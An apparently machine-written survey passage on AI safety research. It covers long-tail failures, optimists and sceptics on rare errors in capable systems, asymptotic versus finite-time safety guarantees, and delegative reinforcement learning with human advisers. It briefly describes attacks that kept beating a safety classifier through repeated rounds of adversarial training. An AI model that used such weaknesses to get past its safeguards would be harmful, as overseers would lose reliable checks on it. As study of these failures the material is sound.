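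One reply is that real losses have a ceiling. For example, an insurer can't owe more than its policy limits. The sceptics mostly accept this, but answer that long tails usually consist of a huge number of unrelated rare failures, each with limited consequences, and that human extinction is the main exception. In a car with 100 subsystems, they count 100⁶, or a trillion, ways for six of them to interact. The figure is about 1.2 billion if order doesn't matter and no subsystem counts twice, which is still far too many to fix one by one. Their opponents object that having many possible failures doesn't necessarily make failure likely, and that real self-driving cars fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

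Large software companies release products full of bugs, fix them later, and still make a great deal of money. This works because their bugs rarely kill anyone or destroy the company. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally connected a component that generated random test orders to the real market. The firm fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then it was ruined.

The value of fixing one failure depends on whether the fix prevents others. If a million unrelated faults each cause a failure once in a billion uses, the overall failure rate is one in a thousand, and fixing a thousand of them lowers it by only 0.1%. If the faults share a cause, one fix could remove them all. Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with injuries in stories gives some evidence for each possibility. Training on earlier attacks made the classifier better at resisting later ones of a different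 kind. But most of the attacks that beat the final classifier also beat the earlier ones, so these weaknesses had survived every round of fixes.

The disagreement is sharper over systems that could threaten humanity. Optimists argue that a system capable of causing such a catastrophe would have to be good at handling new situations, and so would also handle rare cases well. Sceptics reply that its abilities might carry over to new situations even if its grasp of what people want does not. Making the system more capable would then make its rare errors worse. The sceptics don't insist on formal proof, which they see as one of several ways to deal with rare cases.

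### Safe only in the limit

Many theoretical results about safe learning are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as time goes to infinity. An asymptotically safe agent may do any finite amount of damage first, so the guarantee is of little use if learning cannot continue after the first disaster.

*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that it may be hard to prove anything stronger than asymptotic safety. Suppose an agent correctly learns human values from evidence. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays could flip bits in its memory so that it records exactly that sequence. The probability of this is above zero, so nobody can prove that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

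The argument rules out only absolute certainty, which we don't have for bridges or aircraft either, and its author is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. A useful guarantee would give the probability that the agent is within a given distance of optimal by a given time. One reply to the argument suggests that such bounds should be provable for value learning, at least in simple environments, if we generously assume that the agent knows what counts as evidence about human values.

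Another reply is that delegative reinforcement learning already has a non-asymptotic regret bound. The agent hands a decision to a human adviser whenever it isn't confident that the adviser might take the action it is considering. The proof assumes that the adviser never makes an irreversible mistake and always has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. A later version allows a small probability that the adviser causes a disaster. A proposed extension borrows from quantilizers. If the adviser's behaviour loses long-term value only slowly, so does any policy with a small enough Rényi divergence from it. Zhang and colleagues used the same divergence as a penalty in place of KL.
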